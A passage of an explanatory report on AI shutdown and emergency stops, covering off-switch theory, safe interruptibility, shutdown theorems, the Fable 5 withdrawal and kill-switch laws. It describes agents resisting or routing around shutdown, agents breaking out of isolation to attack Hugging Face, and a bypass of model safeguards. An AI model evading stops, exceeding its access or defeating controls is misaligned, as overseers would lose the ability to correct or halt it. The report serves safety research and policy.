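Perez adds that somebody must check whether the sender is allowed to give that particular order. A night-shift worker might have permission to pause an agent but not to delete its files. Both checks should happen outside the agent. If the model decides, a stranger only has to persuade it, and it might also reject a genuine command.

Strict authentication can prevent a necessary stop, for instance when the owner has lost the phone that holds the key. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. The child needs a switch on the oven that works for anybody, like the stop button on an escalator.

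A reasonable compromise is to make the check stricter the more harm a false command could do. If pausing an agent is harmless and easy to reverse, many people could have permission to do it, while restarting the agent, deleting its files or changing its owner would need stronger proof. In the case of the copied display name, a shutdown alone would probably have been just a nuisance, and the deletion and the transfer of privileges did more serious harm. But this compromise doesn't suit an agent that monitors hospital patients, because even a short pause could be dangerous. A public button there might call a member of staff instead.

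People outside the organisation running an agent may be the first to notice that it is causing harm, and they may not know whose agent it is. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible until OpenAI traced the intrusion four days later. A company in this position can block the traffic it sees, but it cannot ask the operator to halt the agents until it identifies them.

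The NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy to trace, for example by adding identifying information to the messages the agents send. If that information includes a contact who is always on duty, an outsider can report a problem without being able to command the agent. The contact can then check the report and order the agent to be stopped.

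## AI systems that learn from being stopped or plan around it

Unlike a lathe, an AI system that learns by trial and error can behave differently after an emergency stop, because the interruption becomes part of the experience it learns from. A system that plans ahead may also try to avoid being stopped, even if it has never been stopped before, because it can predict that being switched off would keep it from finishing its task. These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix the other.

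### A robot that learns to stay indoors

In reinforcement learning, a program receives numerical rewards for its actions and gradually learns to act in ways that earn more. Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, because the outdoor work is more important. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip.

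If a trip takes as long as a round of sorting, going outside now earns 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting does. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its operators still want the boxes from outside and only meant to keep it dry. If it had a way to disable the off switch, it could learn to do that instead, because every trip would then earn 1 again.

A learning system is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it eventually learns to act as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Formally, its expected reward, calculated without any further interruptions, approaches the best possible.

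### Why Q-learning works and Sarsa needs a change

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table of estimates, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, the program moves its estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × (the highest *Q* among the actions available next)
- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × (the *Q* of the action it actually takes next)

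Here *r* is the reward it has just received, and *γ* is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Orseau and Armstrong first change how the robot records an interruption. If the robot records that it tried to carry a box and got nothing, both methods will learn that carrying boxes is worth only 0.5. In Orseau and Armstrong's design, the off switch takes over the robot's behaviour, so the robot records a different action, going back empty-handed.

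Once outside, the robot therefore has two actions, carrying a box for a reward of 1 and going back empty-handed for 0. Q-learning values the trip by the better action. With *γ* close to 1, that makes going outside worth about 1, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa averages over the actions the robot actually takes. Since the robot carries a box only half the time, Sarsa values the trip at about 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

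Orseau and Armstrong prove that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible, as Q-learning already is. When somebody interrupts the robot, the changed program updates its table with an action drawn from the robot's normal behaviour instead of the one the switch imposed.

The proof has conditions that an operator might not accept. The robot must keep trying every action in every situation, so it must be able to recover from any mistake. It also can't learn what lies beyond a point where somebody always stops it, so the switch must sometimes fail when pressed, with a probability that falls towards zero as the robot learns.

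Safe interruptibility also means that the robot learns nothing from being stopped, so it will keep walking out into the rain and somebody will have to keep fetching it. This is fine if the rewards already describe the task correctly, as Orseau and Armstrong assume. But if people stop the robot because it is doing the wrong thing, they have to correct the rewards as well.

Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether methods that adjust a program's behaviour directly, without a table of values, could easily have the same property. Most reinforcement learning for language models uses such methods. A language model usually doesn't learn while it is working, so stopping one task leaves the model unchanged. Interruptions could still distort what it learns later, if its developer trains it on records of past tasks and counts the interrupted ones as failures.

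### The off-switch game

A planning system can treat a stop as an obstacle even if it has never been stopped and has no built-in drive to survive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't do so if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to keep itself on. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, found that seven recent AI models usually complied with requests to stop, but none did so every time. Tests like this use contrived settings and do not show how often agents interfere with a stop in ordinary use.

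In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a planning machine would do better by leaving its off switch alone. In their model, the machine tries to do what is best for a person but isn't certain what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

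In this example, an action is worth +10 to the person if it is a good idea and −20 if it is a bad one. The table shows the average result when the machine estimates a 60% chance that the action is good, and when it estimates 95%.

| Choice | 60% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who is always right | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to a person who is wrong one time in five | 3.2 | 7.4 |

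At 60%, acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. A person who is always right would allow the action only when it is good, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10, or 6, assuming that consulting the person has no drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than the other choices, and is better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

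When the machine is 95% sure its action is good and the person errs one time in five, deferring yields 7.4 and acting yields 8.5. The machine does better by bypassing the switch because the person would block a good action more often than prevent a bad one. At this rate of human error, bypassing the switch yields more whenever the machine is more than about 89% sure. If the machine is 95% sure, deferring yields more only when the person is wrong less than about one time in ten.

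A machine is sometimes right to bypass a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child shouldn't be able to switch the car off. But the machine decides using its own confidence, which may be misplaced, and often is when people have the most reason to stop it. If it puts the chance that an action is good at 95% when the true figure is 60%, it will act at once and lose 2 on average, whereas deferring even to the error-prone person would have gained 3.2.

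Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a machine will remain under the supervision of a person who makes mistakes only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what that person wants. The 95% case shows why representing this uncertainty may not be enough.

The game also assumes that waiting doesn't reduce the payoff. At 95%, deferring to a perfect person gains only 1 over acting at once, so a delay that reduced the payoff by more than 1 would cancel the advantage. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the person and the machine each know things the other doesn't. In these cases, telling either of them more can make the machine defer less.

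### Three theorems about a shutdown button

The off-switch game concerns a machine whose only goal is to serve the person at the switch. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers agents that may have other goals. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley's three theorems suggest that it is hard to meet all these requirements at once. In the theorems, an agent counts as preferring an outcome if it acts as though it does, whatever goes on inside it.

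The first theorem links preferences to the button. An agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers the opposite will try to cause it. The theorem applies when tampering is free and changes only the chance of a press. It also assumes that the agent:

- ranks any two options the same way, whatever else is on offer;
- prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C;
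- thinks at least one step ahead;
- prefers a better chance of an outcome it prefers;
- does not mind shifting probability between outcomes it ranks equally;
- has no objection to tampering with the button as such.

The second theorem adds the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or ranks them equal. It shows that such an agent will rarely be neutral about the button, because a slight improvement to either of two equally ranked outcomes breaks the tie.

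Thornley's example is an agent that prefers to discover more facts. It may shut down early or late, having found between zero and five facts, which gives six early outcomes, six late ones and 36 pairs of one early and one late outcome. The agent can rank the two outcomes as equal in at most six of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one outcome and so has a reason to influence when it shuts down.

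The third theorem covers tampering that takes time and effort, as it does in practice. In some cases, an agent patient enough to be useful will accept a loss now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. Suppose the agent would rather find five facts today and four tomorrow than six today and two tomorrow. If it also prefers six and two to finding six today and then shutting down, it must prefer five and four to six and a shutdown, so it will give up a fact today if that keeps it running tomorrow.

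*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) objects that the first theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. A dog would rather eat something nasty than leave it, but may still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop if asked. The request is also evidence that carrying on may do harm. An agent that cares about people's wishes would violate the last assumption on the list, because it would object to tampering after such a request.

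Thornley doubts that developers could be confident they had trained an agent to object to tampering strongly and generally enough. Thorstad replies that they would need this special training only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore a warning about it, and the theorems do not show that it would be. This is a fair criticism of using the theorems to predict catastrophe. But an operator also has to worry about an agent that finishes deleting a mailbox after its owner has told it to stop, which would require much less indifference to people's wishes.

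### Agents with incomplete preferences

The second theorem depends on complete preferences, so *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have incomplete ones. For example, someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If they liked pistachio and plain mint exactly equally, they would prefer mint with chips to pistachio.

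Thornley's agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It reliably chooses five facts over four if it will shut down at the same moment either way. It chooses at random between an early shutdown and a late one, however many facts each offers. With some further conditions, this means it will not give up anything to change when it shuts down.

The proposal's main attraction is that it works almost regardless of the agent's other goals. Even an agent whose only goal was making paperclips would let people switch it off, though it could do harm before then. The training is also fairly simple. The agent receives less reward if it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length, and it can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before, so its best policy is to choose at random.

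One objection is that someone could exploit an agent's incomplete preferences by offering a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. The agent might then complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this exploitation by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers call this irrational, but for engineering purposes it is enough that a machine can do it.

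Thorstad's objection about performance is harder to answer. In a simple computer game, an agent collects coins and can press a button that extends play from two steps to five. An ordinary learner presses the button and collects more coins in the extra time. The neutral agent presses it only about half the time, and it loses more when the longer game offers more coins. Similarly, a neutral cleaning robot might not make a detour to recharge its battery. Operators would have to decide whether easier shutdown was worth that loss, or have other equipment handle the recharging.

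### Giving the stop order absolute priority

Another approach keeps the agent's goals but ranks obeying a stop order above all of them. A fixed bonus for obeying can't guarantee this ranking. If a machine adds up points, and obeying a stop order is worth 100, it will abandon a job worth 50 but not one worth 150. With a bonus of 1,000, it will still not abandon a job worth more than that.

Benavoli and colleagues propose that the machine rank its options first by whether they comply with the person's shutdown instruction, and consider the task only to break ties. No task is then valuable enough to justify disobeying. Because the ranking depends on what the person has said, a machine told to stay on has no reason to switch itself off.

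The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show how to build such a machine. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is hard to learn from examples of people's choices, which developers commonly use to train language models. A model trained on a thousand cases in which the stop order took priority may have learned only that it usually does.

Giving stop orders absolute priority can also have strange effects when outcomes are uncertain. If the machine applies that priority to probabilities, it would give up any amount of useful work to cut the risk of missing a future stop order from one in a million to one in two million. Designers could limit the rule to orders already received, but the machine might then do too little to keep its receiver working.

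The safety of a machine that always obeys also depends on the orders it receives. Stopping at once could let metal solidify in a smelter or leave a payment half made, unless the engineers have provided an orderly way to stop. The order may also be false. Biyani and colleagues found that when models couldn't check where a request came from, those that most readily obeyed genuine requests to stop were generally also the easiest to stop with a false one. Orders to stop should therefore take priority only if they are authenticated.

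### A machine whose main goal is to be switched off

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops an idea from earlier work: making the machine's main goal to be switched off. Its developers make the off switch hard to reach, so the machine does useful work as a second-best goal. If it is more capable than they expected, it reaches the switch and turns itself off, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

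The design puts the machine inside two sandboxes, barriers that limit what a program can reach, with the off switch between them. The developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can, but the inner one only strong enough to hold a machine that doesn't worry them. For example, they could set up a web page that switches the machine off when it visits. If the machine ever gained unrestricted access to the web, it could visit that page before doing anything else.

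Conitzer sets out four conditions under which the developers would never create a dangerous machine:

1. For every dangerous ability, there is a way to the switch that needs less ability.
2. Abilities grow gradually enough for the developers to test a machine that can reach the switch but is not yet dangerous.
3. That machine goes straight to the switch and presses it.
4. The developers then stop building more capable machines.

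Conitzer calls these assumptions strong, and each could fail. Developers may not foresee every dangerous ability. A machine might manipulate people into switching it off, or start other systems first to make sure it stayed off. Developers might also respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner barrier and trying again, because the machine did not do the job they built it for. After enough rounds, the valve would open only when the machine was already dangerous.

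Training could also undermine the third condition. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a learner that confuses steps towards a goal with the goal itself. If it comes to value the steps towards being switched off, it may stay on to keep taking them. Conitzer presents the idea as an addition to other safety measures. That seems right, because a machine that never reaches the switch still needs another form of control.

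### Stops that do not need the machine's cooperation

All these proposals for planning systems depend on something inside the machine, such as its uncertainty, preferences or goals, that operators can't reliably check before they need to stop it. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) therefore argues for a small, simple shutdown module that can override the machine's actions. Ideally, engineers could verify the module's code, and it would work even if they had made large mistakes in the rest of the system. For an AI agent, the harness or the service holding its access keys could do this job.

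An external stop also gives a planning system less reason to resist. Thornley's first theorem applies only if the agent believes it can change the chance that its shutdown button is pressed. MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, has no way to interfere with its own shutdown, so people can turn it off whatever its goals are.

The same reasoning applies when an agent can partly influence whether it is stopped. Suppose it expects to find five more facts if it keeps running, but would lose one by tampering with the stop. If tampering cuts the chance of a stop from 90% to 40%, the agent gains 2.5 facts on average, which is more than the one it loses. If a second stop path that the agent can't reach keeps the chance at 80%, it gains only 0.5, which is less than it loses. The agent might still tamper if it wrongly expected the second path to fail.

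An agent may be able to get past a barrier even if the barrier lies outside the model. Perez recounts that before the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke out onto the open internet. An external stop works without the agent's cooperation only if the agent cannot change the stop's software, use its passwords or start copies of itself somewhere the stop doesn't cover.

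Orseau and Armstrong point out that people want an agent to prepare for a scheduled interruption, so that the stop disrupts its work as little as possible. But warning an agent that can plan also gives it time to interfere with the stop. An operator who doesn't trust the agent can isolate it before giving the warning, then allow it a minute to save its work before the harness ends the program.

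## Stopping a machine that others depend on

Even a stop that goes as planned can harm people outside the machine, such as those using it, travelling behind it or relying on a service it supplies. Driverless cars are a small-scale example, because each one has to stop somewhere on a road that other people need.

### Where a driverless car should stop

SAE International, which publishes standards for the vehicle industry, calls a driverless car's safe state the "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not finish its trip. The definition does not specify where the car should stop. Stopping in its lane involves the least further driving, but the car may block an ambulance or be hit by another vehicle. It can clear the lane by pulling over, but must then keep driving with whatever fault or damage prompted the stop.

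On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, struck her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as an impact to the side of the car, so it wrongly started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles per hour (11 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

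Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a crash like this one. Clearing the lane would have been reasonable after a light knock to the side, but moving could kill someone under the car, while waiting for a remote worker to check the cameras holds up traffic for a few minutes. A car should therefore stay where it is unless its sensors can rule out that someone is underneath.

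California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. Perez cites this as an example of a regulator's power to halt automated vehicles. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road across the United States. It later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. As in this case, a regulator deciding whether to stop a fleet may depend on the operator for evidence.

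### When a whole fleet waits

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions, blocking some junctions, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and said afterwards that they had crossed more than 7,000 of these junctions that day. But a car would sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that it should go, and so many cars sent requests at once that the replies were delayed.

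A backlog like this can build up quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10, so cars hardly wait. If a power cut raises incoming requests to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes 200 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait five minutes for an answer.

Waiting for confirmation is cautious for one car at a quiet junction, but it is less safe when several cars wait at the same junction during an emergency, because they may block fire engines. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross with fewer confirmations. This deals with one cause, but a failed mobile network or a faulty software update could also halt many cars at once.

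### Warning the train behind

Trains cannot steer around one another, so railways had to deal with this problem early. They divide a line into sections, and signals normally allow only one train into each section at a time. When a train broke down where the signals could not warn the next train, the crew had to warn it themselves.

Perez describes the procedure in a London railway's rule book from 1898. A guard walked back at least three-quarters of a mile (1.2 kilometres) and clipped detonators, small explosive charges, to the rail at set distances. When the wheels of an approaching train set them off, its driver had to stop, then proceed cautiously and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. The rule kept the approaching train from carrying on as normal even if the guard was hurt or could not be seen.

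The method worked less well as trains got faster. At a braking rate of half a metre per second squared, a train needs about 720 metres to stop from 60 miles per hour and 2.9 kilometres from 120. A guard walking at 3 miles per hour would take more than half an hour to cover the longer distance.

Train crews now usually contact the signaller by radio or telephone. They can also clip a wire across the two rails. The signalling system detects trains by passing a current through the rails, and the wire makes it register the section as occupied. The signals behind the train then change to danger automatically. A stalled driverless car has no equally dependable protection, because its hazard lights work only if the drivers behind see them.

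Railways also limit what a passenger's alarm can do. On current British trains, pulling it at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where passengers can get off safely.

This arrangement protects passengers only if they know that somebody has received the alarm. In two incidents on the London Underground, the alarms worked but nobody told the passengers so. In 2013 an electrical fault filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw little response and could not open the doors, so about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. In 2023 around 100 passengers left a train at Clapham Common in a similar way.

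False alarms affect other trains too. One British operator counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

### Data centres that left the grid together

A large change in demand on an electricity grid affects every connected generator within seconds, whereas on a railway there is usually time to warn the next train.

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a piece of equipment failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Automatic switches tried several times to reconnect the line, and each attempt briefly lowered the voltage nearby. There were six dips in 82 seconds.

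Data centres have batteries and generators to protect their computers from such dips. According to NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, the controls at many data centres counted the dips. After three in a minute, they switched the site to its own supply until staff reconnected it by hand. This removed about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand from the grid, roughly the output of a large power station, which the grid's operators had not expected.

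Losing demand disturbs a grid because generators must produce as much power as customers use from one second to the next. When demand drops, the surplus energy makes the generators spin faster, which raises the grid's frequency. The initial rate of the rise is approximately:

rate = *f* × Δ*P* / (2 × *H* × *S*)

*f* is the normal frequency, 60 hertz in North America, and Δ*P* is the lost demand. *S* is the total capacity of the running generators, and *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply that capacity. If *H* is 4 seconds and *S* is 500,000 MW, a plausible figure for the eastern grid in summer, suddenly losing 1,500 MW of demand raises the frequency by about 0.02 hertz per second. On a separate grid with 20,000 MW of generators, the frequency would rise 25 times as fast, by more than half a hertz per second. If the frequency goes too high,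 generators disconnect to prevent damage, which can turn the surplus into a shortage.

In Virginia the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, which was harmless. The voltage also rose, because the local equipment that supports it under heavy demand was still running when demand suddenly fell, and operators had to switch some of it off. The event was a near miss on a very large grid, but data centres are growing, and a future loss of demand could be much bigger.

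Each data centre's controls did what its owner wanted. The danger came from many owners using similar settings, so the same dips disconnected all the data centres. Data centres could stay connected through more dips, at some risk to their equipment, or vary their settings so that they disconnect at different times. They should also reconnect in stages, since 1,500 MW of demand returning at once would cause the opposite problem.

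In September 2025 NERC sent grid companies an alert about large customers of this kind. It recommended that the companies study how these customers behave during faults and agree with them on how they disconnect and reconnect. The companies had to report what they had done, but recommendations in alerts at that level are not binding.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A software service can also stop for all its users at once. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable AI model. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. A small group of organisations received Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive work. Three days later, the company withdrew both versions for all users.

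Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) traces the withdrawal to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon contacted officials on the evening of 11 June. The government and Anthropic disagree about how much notice the company then received. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes and did not explain the threat.

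The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. Users lost access by about 10 pm. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models.

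Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the order came, so few businesses can have come to depend on it, even though Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Those that had could go back to an older model. The same order after six months might have interrupted far more work. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, an ITPro article, quotes the security executive Darren Guccione, who warns that smaller companies are more likely to rely on a single model. He advises listing which business processes depend on which model and preparing a fallback for the important ones.

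Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had trained an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding, and passed them to an older model.

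Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. The company said that withdrawing models over such findings would halt nearly all releases across the industry. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask.

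An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none matched Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said it would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. In a later Axios article, *They screwed us* (2026), officials also accused Anthropic of failing to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity.

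If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the withdrawal took little away from attackers. The government could still have worried that finding a first bypass after two days meant worse ones would follow, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a much broader one. Outsiders cannot tell how serious the risk was, because the government published neither the order nor a specific security finding.

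The companies also objected to the procedure. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. OpenAI, which had limited the release of its own model at the government's request, said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### How often anybody stops a harmful AI system

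The withdrawal was unusual, judging by Perez's study of AI incidents. Perez took 1,480 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and used 80 of them to develop a set of questions. Two language models from rival companies then answered the questions for the other 1,400, each without access to the other's answers. The questions covered whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and, if nothing had, whether it could have been stopped. Perez settled disagreements by rules registered in advance and decided the hard cases personally.

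AI was incidental to the harm in 187 cases. The table shows the results for the remaining 1,213.

| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A company or other private body withdrew the system | 76 | 6.3% |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 | 3.4% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical device in the system stopped it | 32 | 2.6% |
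| Nobody used an available stop | 340 | 28.0% |
| A stop was technically possible, but nobody had the legal authority | 506 | 41.7% |
| The technology for a stop did not exist | 126 | 10.4% |

The last three rows make up the 80% of incidents with no stop. They include systems withdrawn after the harm was over, which Perez's rules do not count as stops, so the figure is not the share of harmful systems that kept running. In one case, a security robot hit a small child in a shopping mall and went back to its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the study records no stop.

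The database also tends to omit harm that somebody prevented, so we can't use the share of incidents with a stop to judge how well stopping works in general.

The finding about legal authority is also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The finding also depends heavily on one rule, which classifies deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. Reliable screening for such content does not exist, so another researcher could reasonably call many of these cases technical.

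The pattern reverses for systems that act by themselves. A stop was possible but missing for 35 of them, and for 30 of those the gap was technical. Fifteen of the 30 were vehicles, eight were robots and six were software agents, so this is thin evidence about agents that handle email or payments, although it fits what is known about them. Systems that act by themselves were also stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for systems with no autonomy. Perez does not know whether the difference is because people are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous.

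### Who may order a stop

Anybody may press the stop button on an escalator, but stopping an AI model can cut off millions of users at once, so the law has to settle who may do it and on what evidence. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Among these, only the laws of the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam provide for stopping a system while it is running. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or someone's right to use it.

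Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. The system's maker must build it, and the organisation using the system must put somebody in charge of it. No public authority may press it, and the article does not specify what evidence would justify pressing it. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices.

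The table compares this rule with other laws and proposals.

| Measure | Who decides on a stop | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing the system | Not specified | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| South Korea's informatization law | The head of any central government agency | Imminent danger to life or health | In force |
| Vietnam's AI law | The developer or provider, or a government agency | A serious incident | In force since March |
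| California's SB 1047 | The developer | Conditions the developer set in advance | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | The Department of Homeland Security | A defined type of incident | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | The commerce secretary | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Not passed |
| California's recommendations | State officials | An emergency | No bill yet |

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down a model, its training and any versions of it under their control. It would also have required them to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez found only one other proposal that took account of the harm a shutdown could do. Because the clause set no limit on acceptable disruption, a developer could have used it as an excuse to delay. Without such a clause, though, a developer might shut down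 a model without warning the hospital or power company that was using it.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order a slowdown as well as a shutdown, which might spare some of the people who depend on a model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could bring a penalty of $20 million a day.

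Ted Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. The sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill might not have applied to that break-in, because it covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

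The FRONTIER Act's power applies more to development. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's work on AI. ITPro reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a third bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, on 16 September. A House member introduced a separate bill with the same name eight days later.

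California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047 but returned to the idea of a kill switch after AI agents' break-ins that summer. An order he signed on 18 September asked experts how the state might require one. The order did not itself require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The experts' recommendations came out on 18 November, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers would have to show that they can shut their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

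IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* raises the question of who should decide whether to stop a model built into a company's software, the software's maker or the company using it. The maker can act for all its customers at once but may not know how a shutdown would affect each of them. A customer knows how it would be affected but can stop only its own copy. It would make sense to let either one stop the system in an emergency, and to require the maker to warn its customers first if there is time.

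### Limiting and challenging an order

Older safety laws offer some ways to limit the damage from a mistaken order. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close a plant, and the labour secretary has to ask a court to do it. The US environmental regulator can itself issue an emergency order if going to court is not feasible, but the order lasts no more than 60 days. A time limit would suit AI models well because officials could act within hours on incomplete evidence, but would then have to justify continuing the stop while users went without the service.

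Courts can also overturn a stop, though often too late to prevent its effects. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the suspension, partly because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then replaced the order with another that had the same effect. Perez cites research that found deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Some of that decline might have happened anyway after such a large spill.

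### What the 737 MAX needed before it could fly again

The order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX provided for the people who were depending on the aircraft then, and a later order set out how the aircraft could return to service. Two of the planes had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

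China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, European regulators followed on 12 March, and the US FAA did so on 13 March. None of them waited for investigators to establish the cause. The FAA's order took effect at once but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

The aircraft stayed on the ground for 20 months. In November 2020 the FAA lifted its order and set conditions that each one had to meet before it carried passengers again. Airlines had to:

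- install new flight-control software, which compares two sensors and does not push the nose down repeatedly;
- install new display software that warns the crew when the sensors disagree;
- move some of the wiring that controls the tail;
- test the sensors and make a flight without passengers.

Pilots also needed new procedures and training. The FAA set no return date when it grounded the aircraft. This kept commercial pressure out of the decision about when the aircraft was safe, but airlines couldn't plan their schedules. Regulators can reduce that uncertainty by publishing early what evidence they will accept, even if they can't say how long it will take to produce.

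Fable 5's return followed a similar course on a smaller scale. Anthropic trained the new classifier, government researchers tested it, and access returned in stages. But the government published no conditions for lifting the controls, so customers had little basis for guessing whether the model would be unavailable for a week or a year.

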